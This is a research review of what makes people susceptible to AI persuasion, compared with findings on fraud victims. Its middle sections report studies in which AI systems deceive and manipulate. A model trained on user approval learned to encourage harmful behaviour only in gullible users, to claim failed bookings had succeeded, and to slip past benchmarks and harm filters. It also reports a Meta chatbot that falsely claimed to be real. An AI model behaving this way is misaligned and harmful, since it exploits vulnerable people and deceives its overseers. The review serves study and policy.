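In the footbridge dilemma, older people who changed sides had scored lower on nine of the ten parts of an IQ test than those who did not. There was no such pattern in the switch dilemma, or among younger people in either dilemma. In an analysis of both age groups, an IQ 15 points lower went with about two and a half times the odds of changing sides on the footbridge. This fits the Chicago finding that people with weaker cognition are more susceptible to scams, but the link appeared in only one of the two dilemmas, so it could be partly chance. The older participants were also unusually able, with an average IQ of 116, so the experiment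 may understate the effect of cognitive decline.

It is hard to say how much of the difference between the age groups is due to age itself. Only 9 of the 74 older people had ever used a system like ChatGPT, so some may have been reacting to a new and impressive machine. The researchers adjusted for experience, but nine people are too few for the adjustment to be very reliable. The content of the argument may also have mattered. Most participants approved of pulling the switch, so the AI usually argued against it on the grounds that killing is wrong. Tamura and colleagues cite earlier research in which older people gave more weight to moral rules, which would make them more receptive to that argument.

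The experiment also had no group that read a human's argument, or that answered twice without reading an argument. Some people would have changed their minds without AI. And because neither dilemma has a correct answer, changing sides may be a sign of open-mindedness.

### Advice from an AI that is always wrong

Questions with correct answers can show whether people will accept an AI's wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 such questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants answered them all and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

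In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. It built up a record over the first four questions, with the "helpful" version always arguing for the correct answer and the "unhelpful" version for the wrong one. Both versions agreed with the participant on two of these questions, so flattery couldn't explain any difference between the versions. On the fifth question, the AI always argued against the participant's answer.

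Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how often the AI persuaded participants on the fifth question.

| Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Told the correct answers? | AI always right so far | AI always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
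| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback relied less on an adviser with a bad record. Even so, after giving four wrong answers in a row, the AI persuaded 61% of those who were unsure of their own answer. Without feedback, the AI's record made no measurable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance.

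The third experiment matters most here because the AI always argued for a false answer, against people who were 95% confident in the right one. The experiment also randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times. The AI was more persuasive in conversation, succeeding 42% of the time overall, compared with 17% when participants saw only a one-line message naming its answer.

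Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. When the AI disagreed with them on the first four questions of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true but only 48% of the time if it was false. Yet people who had heard four false answers were no warier on the fifth question, so they could reject a claim without concluding that the AI was unreliable.

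They also struggled to tell mistakes from deceit. In the first experiment, people whose adviser was always wrong thought it about equally likely that the AI had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had told it to mislead them. In a fraud, this confusion could lose victims money, because someone who mistakes a thief for an incompetent broker may stay in contact.

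These results probably represent a high level of persuasion, because participants had no money at stake, the questions suited a well-informed AI, and the researchers measured agreement immediately. In ordinary life, though, feedback is often slower or absent, and fraud victims usually get it after their money is gone.

### AI against human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 386 participants were American adults with an average age of 37, and some of them played the adviser. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. The AI succeeded in 83% of its conversations and the humans in 65%, but those figures include conversations in which the adviser argued for an answer the participant had already given, which takes little persuasion. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, the AI succeeded about 71% of the time and the humans about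 48%.

A good record helped the AI. On the last question, an AI that had always been right succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The humans were at a disadvantage, however. They weren't experts, and they argued against their own original answers about half the time because the researchers assigned positions at random. The humans' messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

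The experiment by Gressel and colleagues therefore shows that an AI can outperform amateurs over a week of text messages. But Jones and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which AI influenced political opinions about as effectively as expert political consultants and expert debaters. Tamura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues that found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders. None of these findings show how an AI would compare with a practised fraudster.

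Romance scammers spend weeks earning trust, but an AI adviser seems to start with a good deal of it, at least on science questions. On the first question, before it had any track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. People lose that trust if they see the AI fail.

### What the fraud questionnaire predicts

Jones and colleagues also gave the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II) to participants in the first three experiments. Their study is therefore one of the few direct tests of whether a measure from fraud research predicts persuasion by AI.

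Scores on the scale slightly predicted whom the AI persuaded. The link was weak and inconsistent within each experiment, but with all three combined, the AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in score. If the AI persuaded 60% of people with average scores, it would persuade about 64% of those one standard deviation above the average and 56% of those one standard deviation below. By comparison, feedback cut the success rate of the always-wrong adviser in the third experiment by 27 points, from 48% to 21%.

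Most of the link came from one of the scale's ten parts, *need for cognition*, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. People with more of it were harder to persuade, also by 3.9 points per standard deviation. It was the only part whose link remained statistically significant after correcting for testing all ten, and this was clear only for the change in people's confidence. Its link to whether people changed their answers narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054). People who liked advertising and people who tended to act without planning seemed slightly easier to persuade, but neither result remained significant after the correction.

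The explanation Jones and colleagues suggest is plausible, because the AI produced fluent arguments full of information, and finding the flaw in one takes effort. Some fraud research fits this account. Among the students surveyed about telephone and online fraud, victims were less interested in finding out the truth than non-victims. In Walzak's experiment, young adults who took longer to answer were better at telling scams from honest offers.

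Participants completed the questionnaire after the conversations, which is a weakness because someone who had just changed their mind several times might describe themselves as easier to persuade, or as less fond of hard thinking. Giving people the scale a week earlier would rule this out. The participants were also undergraduates with an average age of about 21, and the fourth experiment, which included older adults, did not use the scale. The study therefore doesn't show whether StP-II predicts how a 75-year-old would respond to an AI.

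### Expertise and knowing the answer

Participants also rated their expertise in physics, logic and probability. They were more accurate in the subjects they rated highly, but no harder to persuade in them. In probability, those who rated themselves highly were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade.

Being sure of the particular answer protected people much more. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI would talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference when people were wrong. The AI corrected them 83% of the time at 50% confidence and 77% at 90%, so confident people weren't just ignoring the AI.

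Fraud research shows a similar split between general and specific knowledge. Scores on a general knowledge quiz didn't predict who fell for phishing emails, but people who had already heard of a particular scam were less likely to lose money to it. In both cases, knowing something specific that contradicts the story seems to help.

Confidence is a poor substitute for that knowledge. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong about 45% of the time. Fraud researchers have also found that some victims overestimate their financial knowledge, so a person may feel sure of their judgement in general and still be unable to check a particular claim.

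### The youngest adults and wrong explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found little sign that older people are worse at noticing when AI is wrong. We would expect them to be worse if they were more vulnerable to AI in general. Each of the 205 adults in the study saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and participants rated how much they trusted each explanation from 1 to 7.

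| Age | Trust when the AI was wrong | Trust when it was right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 4.49 | 4.63 | 0.14 |
| 25–34 | 4.42 | 4.93 | 0.51 |
| 35–44 | 4.09 | 4.57 | 0.48 |
| 45–54 | 4.49 | 5.09 | 0.60 |
| 55–64 | 4.75 | 5.32 | 0.57 |
| 65 and over | 3.87 | 4.94 | 1.07 |

The youngest adults barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For most ages, the ratings don't support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that older people were more sceptical. People aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers more than any other group did. They trusted right answers more still, so the gap between their two ratings was larger than the youngest group's. In signal detection terms, they discriminated better than the youngest group but were no more cautious. The group aged 65 and over looked sceptical, but it had only five members.

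Education shows the same pattern. Average trust in wrong answers was between 4.34 and 4.54 at every level of education, from high school to doctorate. The gap between trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones was larger among people with at least a bachelor's degree (0.51 to 0.59) than among people without one (0.19 to 0.26), mainly because people with degrees trusted right answers more.

The statistical tests make these differences look more certain than they are. Fan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, although each person gave 40. They recruited participants from a university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers had to have completed at least 500 tasks to take part. Many of the youngest participants were probably students, while the older ones were probably online workers, whose experience might have made them more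 careful raters.

The explanations fooled people most when the answers were hard to check. On easy questions, trust fell from about 5.0 for right answers to 3.7 for wrong ones. On hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. They did the same on questions about medicine and health, and about business and management. Participants in the Japanese experiment were also more likely to change sides on dilemmas they had found difficult.

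These results don't contradict those of Tamura and colleagues. Most of the older people who rated explanations were between 25 and 64, not in their seventies, and they judged facts instead of moral questions. Someone good at spotting a false claim could still be open to a new moral argument. But together the two studies make it hard to claim that susceptibility to AI simply rises with age.

### Trust in AI and knowledge of AI

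The evidence is mixed on whether people who say they trust AI are more easily persuaded by it. In the study of wrong explanations, people who strongly or somewhat trusted AI at the start gave wrong answers ratings of 4.6 to 4.8, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 among those who distrusted it. In the Japanese experiment, trust in AI didn't predict who changed sides in either dilemma, but that study was small and could have missed a modest effect.

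The two studies may also disagree because they measured different things. Someone who trusts AI will give it a high trust rating but won't necessarily act on its advice. Jones and colleagues found a wide gap between trust and *reliance*, which means acting on advice. In the first experiment, the AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people on the fifth question, yet the same group later rated its reliability at an average of only 2.5 out of 7.

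*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured trust and reliance separately among 407 British adults with an average age of 41. Participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for risks, and participants approved or rejected the budget. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again.

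Between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget switched to rejecting it, depending on which of four versions of the assistant they had talked to. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. People who thought the assistant was competent were somewhat more likely to follow it, but they rated its competence after deciding, so some may have rated it to justify their choice.

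Surprisingly, participants with higher AI literacy thought the assistant less competent but were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it (β = 0.18). Participants reported their literacy by rating their familiarity with seven AI-related items. By a rough conversion, someone one standard deviation higher in literacy was seven to nine percentage points more likely to follow the assistant.

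Familiarity with AI may make people overconfident in their ability to judge its advice. But the participants may have judged it well, since the invented scenario had no correct answer. People who claim to know a lot about AI may also just be more confident in general. Yazan and colleagues cite other research in which people who did worse on an objective test of AI literacy were more receptive to AI. The safest conclusion is that how well people say they know AI is a poor guide to whether they will resist it.

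AI literacy also predicted people's decisions, but not how much their confidence in the experts fell. Similarly, Kircanski and colleagues found that excitement and anger made people keener to buy a product without making them believe the advertisement more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. In fraud, the harm comes from what people do, so a trait that predicts changes of opinion may not identify who would send money.

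### Flattery and warmth

Fraudsters compliment their targets and try to be liked, and some of the conversations that Jones and colleagues recorded suggest that flattery helps AI too. The AI's odds of success were about 1.8 times as high when it flattered the participant, after adjusting for its other tactics. Flattery in the AI's opening message also went with success, which suggests that it wasn't just flattering people who had already begun to agree.

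The other experiments had the opposite result. Fan and colleagues reported that people generally trusted a neutral tone more than a flattering or emotional one, especially when the explanation cited sources or statistics. In the flood-barrier experiment, a neutral assistant that did not refer to the person's background was the most persuasive of the four. Adding praise and emojis reduced the shift away from the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

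Those two experiments deliberately varied the tone, so they are better evidence of cause than conversations in which no one controlled when the AI flattered. But they involved exam questions and a city budget, tasks where people want competence. None of the participants was looking for company, as the target of a romance scam might be.

### Age and education in the political experiments

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, and they could in principle settle whether age or education affects who is persuaded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. But their three research questions were about how a model's size, training and strategies affect its persuasiveness.

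One of their results bears indirectly on personal traits. The researchers gave some models information about the participant, in some versions including age, gender and political views, so that the models could tailor their arguments. This increased the average shift in opinion by only 0.43 percentage points. By comparison, telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinion 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

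Knowing someone's age or politics evidently didn't help the models much in choosing what to say, but some people may still have been easier to persuade than others. If older people responded more strongly to every argument, age would predict who was persuaded even though tailoring would add nothing.

The petition study's results held after adjustment for age, gender, education and income. This means chance differences in those traits between the groups didn't produce the effect, but the effect could still have differed between people aged 25 and 75. Testing that would require comparing the effect by age.

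*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this directly. Participants debated an issue with a human or an AI, and the study checked whether gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment or politics predicted moving towards the opponent's view. Only politics did, with Republicans having 60% higher odds of greater agreement than Democrats. Age and education made no clear difference. The analysis combined human and AI opponents, so it tested how persuadable people were in debates generally, rather than by AI specifically. The result for Republicans was also quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 6% to 141%, and could easily be chance given how many traits were compared.

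Experiments like these may also overstate how much AI changes people's views in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation about a policy proposal moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. An AI that covertly worked the proposal into people's conversations over eight weeks had about a tenth of that effect. A trait that predicts who is persuaded by direct argument might not predict who is persuaded by occasional hints.

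### How the predictors compare

The next table shows the evidence from fraud research alongside the evidence on AI. The effects are on different scales, so they can't be ranked by size. There is no AI evidence on loneliness because none of these experiments reported testing it, although a friendly AI companion might exploit that trait.

| Predictor | Support in fraud research | Support in AI persuasion | Size of the effect with AI |
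|---|---|---|---|
| Older age | No clear effect on how often people lose money; larger losses | Mixed: more changes of moral judgement, but the youngest were worst at telling right explanations from wrong | 39% against 23%, and 41% against 32%, changed sides; trust gap of 0.14 points at 18–24 and 0.57 at 55–64 |
| Weaker cognition | Modest link, mostly from questionnaires | One dilemma out of two, among older people | About 2.5 times the odds of changing sides per 15 IQ points |
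| Less education | Inconsistent | Mixed: worse at telling right explanations from wrong, but no clear effect in debates | Trust gap of about 0.2 points without a degree and 0.5 to 0.6 with one |
| High StP-II score | Grew out of research on scam compliance; few checks against later losses | Weak but reliable when three experiments are combined; young people only | 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation |
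| Low need for cognition | Indirect, from research on deliberation and interest in the truth | Carries most of the StP-II link | 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation |
| Lack of general expertise | A general-knowledge quiz didn't predict falling for phishing | No protection from self-rated expertise | None detected |
| Doubt about the particular answer | Indirect: people who had heard of a particular scam were safer | The most consistent predictor | AI overturned correct answers 82% of the time at 50% confidence and 60% at 90% |
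| Trust | General trust in people didn't predict who fell for a fake agency | Trust in AI predicts trust ratings, but didn't predict changing sides | About 1 point out of 7 in ratings of wrong answers |
| Self-reported AI literacy | No equivalent | More reliance in one experiment | Roughly 7 to 9 percentage points per standard deviation |
| Loneliness | Matters in some types of scam | Not tested in these experiments | Unknown |

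## Do AI systems single out vulnerable users?

Fraudsters drop people who ignore them and concentrate on people who respond. An AI system trained to get responses could end up doing the same, even if nobody meant to cheat anyone. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a small AI model on the approval of simulated users, and it learned to give harmful advice to the few who approved of it and good advice to everyone else. It is much less clear whether today's chatbots treat vulnerable users differently.

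Online advertising already selects people in this way. In November 2025, Reuters described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook (republished in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system chooses advertisements to match each user's interests. Meta says the documents give a selective view of how it deals with fraud.

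The advertising system needs only a click, not information about anyone's age or state of mind. It increases people's exposure to fraud, but criminals still write the advertisements. A chatbot writes its own messages, so it could also adapt its approach to each person.

### A chatbot trained on approval

Developers usually refine a chatbot using ratings from paid reviewers. User ratings, such as a thumbs-up, are free and reflect what customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could go wrong if a developer trained on user ratings instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios.

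No real users took part. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model replied to simulated users, whose situations another AI model had written. One user might be struggling with a temptation to take drugs.
2. An AI model playing the user rated the conversation. This rating was the reward.
3. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down.
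4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made the model more likely to produce replies like those in the first group and less likely to produce replies like those in the second.

The researchers repeated these steps until the ratings stopped rising. They never instructed the model to manipulate anyone.

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could get a better rating. The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training in all four settings the researchers tried.

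| Setting | What earned a better rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
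| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, of whom as few as 2% were gameable. Background information suggested that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

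After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave the others appropriate advice. When the researchers gave it two stories that differed only in the user's character, it treated the two users differently.

### Why so few users are enough

Some simple arithmetic shows why such a small group can have this effect. Suppose that a share *g* of users are gameable. Harmful advice raises a gameable user's rating by *a* and lowers anyone else's by *b*. The average rating then changes as follows:

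harmful advice to everyone: *ga* − (1 − *g*)*b*

harmful advice to gameable users only: *ga*

If *g* is 2%, giving everyone harmful advice raises the average rating only if *a* is more than 49 times *b*. Giving it only to gameable users raises the average however small that group is. Training for the highest average rating therefore favours treating the two groups differently, as long as the model can tell them apart. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened when gameable users were less than 2% of users.

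The model could easily tell users apart because their background information contained a clear hint. Real users don't come with such a description. Suppose a model could correctly classify only 70% of each group, about as well as the six-question financial vulnerability scale predicted fraud. Only 4.5% of the users it flagged would be gameable, and giving harmful advice to everyone it flagged would produce a net gain only if *a* were more than 21 times *b*. Weak clues would therefore offer people some protection. But a chatbot with months of someone's conversations has far more information than six answers provide, so it could probably classify users more accurately.

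The researchers got similar results when the background information didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, so the clue doesn't have to be gullibility. Any feature that goes with easy approval might work, possibly including muddled sentences or frequent mentions of living alone. However, the researchers didn't test age or cognitive decline. "Gameable" also means something narrower than "susceptible" does in fraud research, since a person who gives a thumbs-up to bad advice wouldn't necessarily send money to a stranger.

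Paid reviewers are harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply. It can still mislead them as a group. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led models to mislead reviewers about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The Wen study involved real people, which makes the simulated results more believable, but it didn't test whether the models singled out individuals.

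The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. It quite often proposed manipulating or deceiving people for their own benefit, but only rarely stated a harmful aim. A person who checked the reasoning for malice would therefore have missed most of the problem.

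### Why average scores miss it

Developers often check a model with *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions. Williams and colleagues used benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than the original model. When only 2% of the users in training were gameable, any difference disappeared.

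Averaging explains part of this. If a model gives harmful advice to only 2% of users, its overall rate of harmful advice is at most 2%. A model that gives every user harmful advice one time in 50 could have the same rate. But the first model would do much more damage to the people it targets, because they might get harmful advice every time. A larger test would measure the average more precisely without revealing which kind of model it was.

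The test questions are the other part of the explanation. A standard question usually includes no information about who is asking, so it lacks the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour. The measured rate of that behaviour could then be zero, however many questions there are. A better test would give the model the same question from pairs of users who differ in only one respect, such as whether they seem confused, and compare the replies.

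### Fixes that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them might have concluded that the problem was solved.

They then used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge which conversations were harmful and removed those from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a detailed set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

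In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was arguably worse, since a traveller will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist but may never find out that the weather advice hid an error.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge detected most of the harmful conversations, but the filter still failed because the model learned from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking and risky-choice settings, the filter failed because the judge often detected nothing wrong.

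### Will newer models manipulate people if asked?

The models in the 2024 experiment were small, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result wasn't limited to Llama. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeting, but it didn't measure how often this happens in commercial products, whose developers combine many kinds of training.

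Two later evaluations tested a different risk, that newer models will manipulate people when someone gives them a reason to. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with a total of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They gave the model a hidden goal of moving each person towards one side of a question about public policy, finance or health.

In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or make things up. A comparison group read one-sided information cards without talking to an AI. Participants rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after, and then decided whether to act on them, including by committing money.

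The model's responses contained manipulative cues 30.3% of the time when the researchers asked for them, and 8.8% of the time when the model had only the hidden goal. The lower figure is more worrying in one way, because nobody had asked for manipulation. A company that told a chatbot to sell a product, without saying how, might also get some manipulation.

Conversations with the model could change people's beliefs and actions, but the model was not consistently more persuasive when it used manipulative cues more often. A count of cues is therefore a poor measure of harm. One false claim that a person believes could do more damage than ten clumsy appeals to fear. The results also differed between topics and countries, so findings about financial advice in Britain may not hold for health advice in India.

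Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of vulnerable groups to future work. Their overall rates don't show whether the model used more manipulative cues with people who seemed lonely or confused, or whether the cues worked better on them. The participants also came from websites where people do small paid tasks, which probably have few users with serious cognitive problems.

The other evaluation tested which requests to persuade a model will accept. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to support for terrorism and other serious crimes. The researchers told each model to persuade a simulated user who disagreed with a statement, and a second AI model judged whether the first had tried. When the statements were clearly harmful, even the most cautious of four leading models tried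 about a quarter of the time.

The team tested newer models in February 2026. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now made almost no attempts to persuade on the clearly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost every case, whereas the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35%.

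Gemini attempted persuasion about 90% of the time on the low reasoning setting and about 25% on the high one, compared with 35% for the earlier model. The rates also rose and fell sharply from one Gemini release to the next, so they are a poor guide to later versions.

Kowal and colleagues also disagree with Google about whether Gemini 3 Pro is better at manipulation than its predecessor, as well as more willing. Google said it had seen no evidence that the model was better. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing a participant's belief roughly doubled in Google's data, although there were too few participants to rule out chance. The results are therefore compatible with a large increase in persuasive power or with none.

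GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused less often on some other topics, turning down only 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for weakening human control over AI. A model could present its own overseers with arguments for weakening human control.

None of this shows that a model will single out vulnerable people on its own. A model that refuses to promote terrorism might still learn to flatter its most dependent users, because no single flattering reply looks harmful. It is also possible that a model that complies with every request treats all users alike. A model's willingness to comply with harmful requests matters most when a person or company has already decided whom to target, as in the criminal uses of AI.

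### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

A chatbot can harm a vulnerable person even if it treats everyone the same. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and never fully recovered his concentration. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening.

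He came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta, on Facebook Messenger. His first message was the letter "T", apparently typed by mistake. The chatbot's replies were flirtatious from then on. He wrote that he'd had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for a romantic conversation. The chatbot said it had romantic feelings for him and suggested they meet. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him it was and gave him an address in New York.

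His wife feared that someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She and their daughter tried to talk him out of going, and she hid his phone. He left on the evening of 25 March 2025 and fell on his way to the train, injuring his head and neck. He died three days later.

The conversation resembled a romance scam, including quick affection and a false identity. The blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles appeared beside the chatbot's name and may also have made the chatbot seem trustworthy. But nobody was trying to take his money. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the company's chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on keeping people engaged.

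The evidence suggests that the chatbot did not single him out. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta personas. They also flirted, suggested meeting in person without being asked, and claimed to be real. Meta's internal rules didn't restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. The design therefore seems to have been the same for all users, and to have done the most harm to someone who couldn't see through it. But one reporter's conversations can't rule out that the chatbot went further with a user who seemed confused.

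A single case can show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens or whether it happens more to older or cognitively impaired people. This one is unusually well documented because the family gave Reuters the full conversation, which was only about a thousand words long. We can't be sure that he would have stayed at home if the chatbot had admitted to being an AI, though his daughter thought the truth would probably have deterred him. The word "AI" did appear in small print under the chatbot's name, and a notice at the top said that AI had generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed that notice off the screen.

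Estimating how common such harm is would require records from the companies. In July 2026, two US senators cited this case in letters to OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies (Senate Special Committee on Aging, 2026). They asked how many users the companies had in each age group, whether they tracked deaths, hospitalisations and financial losses, and whether the patterns differed between older and younger users. They also asked what safeguards existed for people with cognitive impairment.

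With those figures, researchers could compare rates of harm across age groups, which would be more useful than a list of tragic cases. They would still need to account for how much each group uses the products. According to the letters, the share of older Americans who use AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, so the number of cases involving older people could rise even if chatbots became no more dangerous.

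### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the Act's ban on manipulative techniques, this ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour and significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

The words "or effect" also appear in the headings of *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. They mean that if a model learned to exploit confused users through training on their approval, its developer could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody had intended this.

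The harm threshold excludes much of what the experiments measured. According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. For the related ban on manipulative techniques, the factors in the guidelines include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up. The threshold would probably cover the loss of someone's savings but not a false claim about a booking.

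The listed vulnerabilities don't match the research on fraud very well. The list includes age, which is a poor predictor of how often people lose money, but doesn't name loneliness, which is linked to losses in some types of scam. A lonely 45-year-old without a disability might have less protection under this clause than a healthy and sceptical 75-year-old, although the separate ban on manipulative techniques could still apply.

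A chatbot that flirts with everyone is a harder case, because it may not be exploiting any particular vulnerability. The death in New Jersey happened outside the EU, but a similar case inside it could depend on what the chatbot did after the user mentioned a stroke and confusion. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, calls for case-by-case assessment and notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

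The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an online guide to the law. An amending law in 2026 added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December. These have nothing to do with age or disability and cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

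Enforcement is at an early stage. Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was hiring 38 more people in July 2026 to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission counts harmful manipulation among the risks these companies must address.

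To find out whether a chatbot exploits confused users, inspectors will need to compare its replies to people who seem confused with its replies to people who don't. They may also need access to its training data, which normally only the developer has. Williams and colleagues found that an AI judge could detect the obvious kinds of manipulation in conversations like those used in training.

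## Are people who oversee AI vulnerable in the same ways?

Regulators usually inspect an AI system after people have been using it for a while. Day to day, the people best placed to stop a bad output are overseers, such as a doctor who reviews a suggested diagnosis or a programmer who approves an agent's commands.

Few overseers are old or cognitively impaired, so any vulnerability they share with fraud victims would come mainly from the situation. Fraud victims often decide in a hurry and alone, trusting someone who seems official and whose story they have no practical way to check. If those conditions make ordinary people easier to deceive, they may do the same to trained reviewers, though fraud research offers only limited evidence for this.

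Studies of people who check machine output provide a more direct test. Most concern *automation bias*, accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that aviation researchers described this bias first and medical researchers found it later. These studies show how often reviewers miss errors, but the errors aren't attempts to persuade, so the studies provide only limited evidence of how reviewers would handle deception.

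### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free LLM recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some wrong recommendations scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. The second group received wrong recommendations in three of the six cases. If they did as well on the other three as the first group did overall, their first-choice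 diagnoses were right only about 62% of the time when the recommendations were wrong.

About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the averages suggest. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

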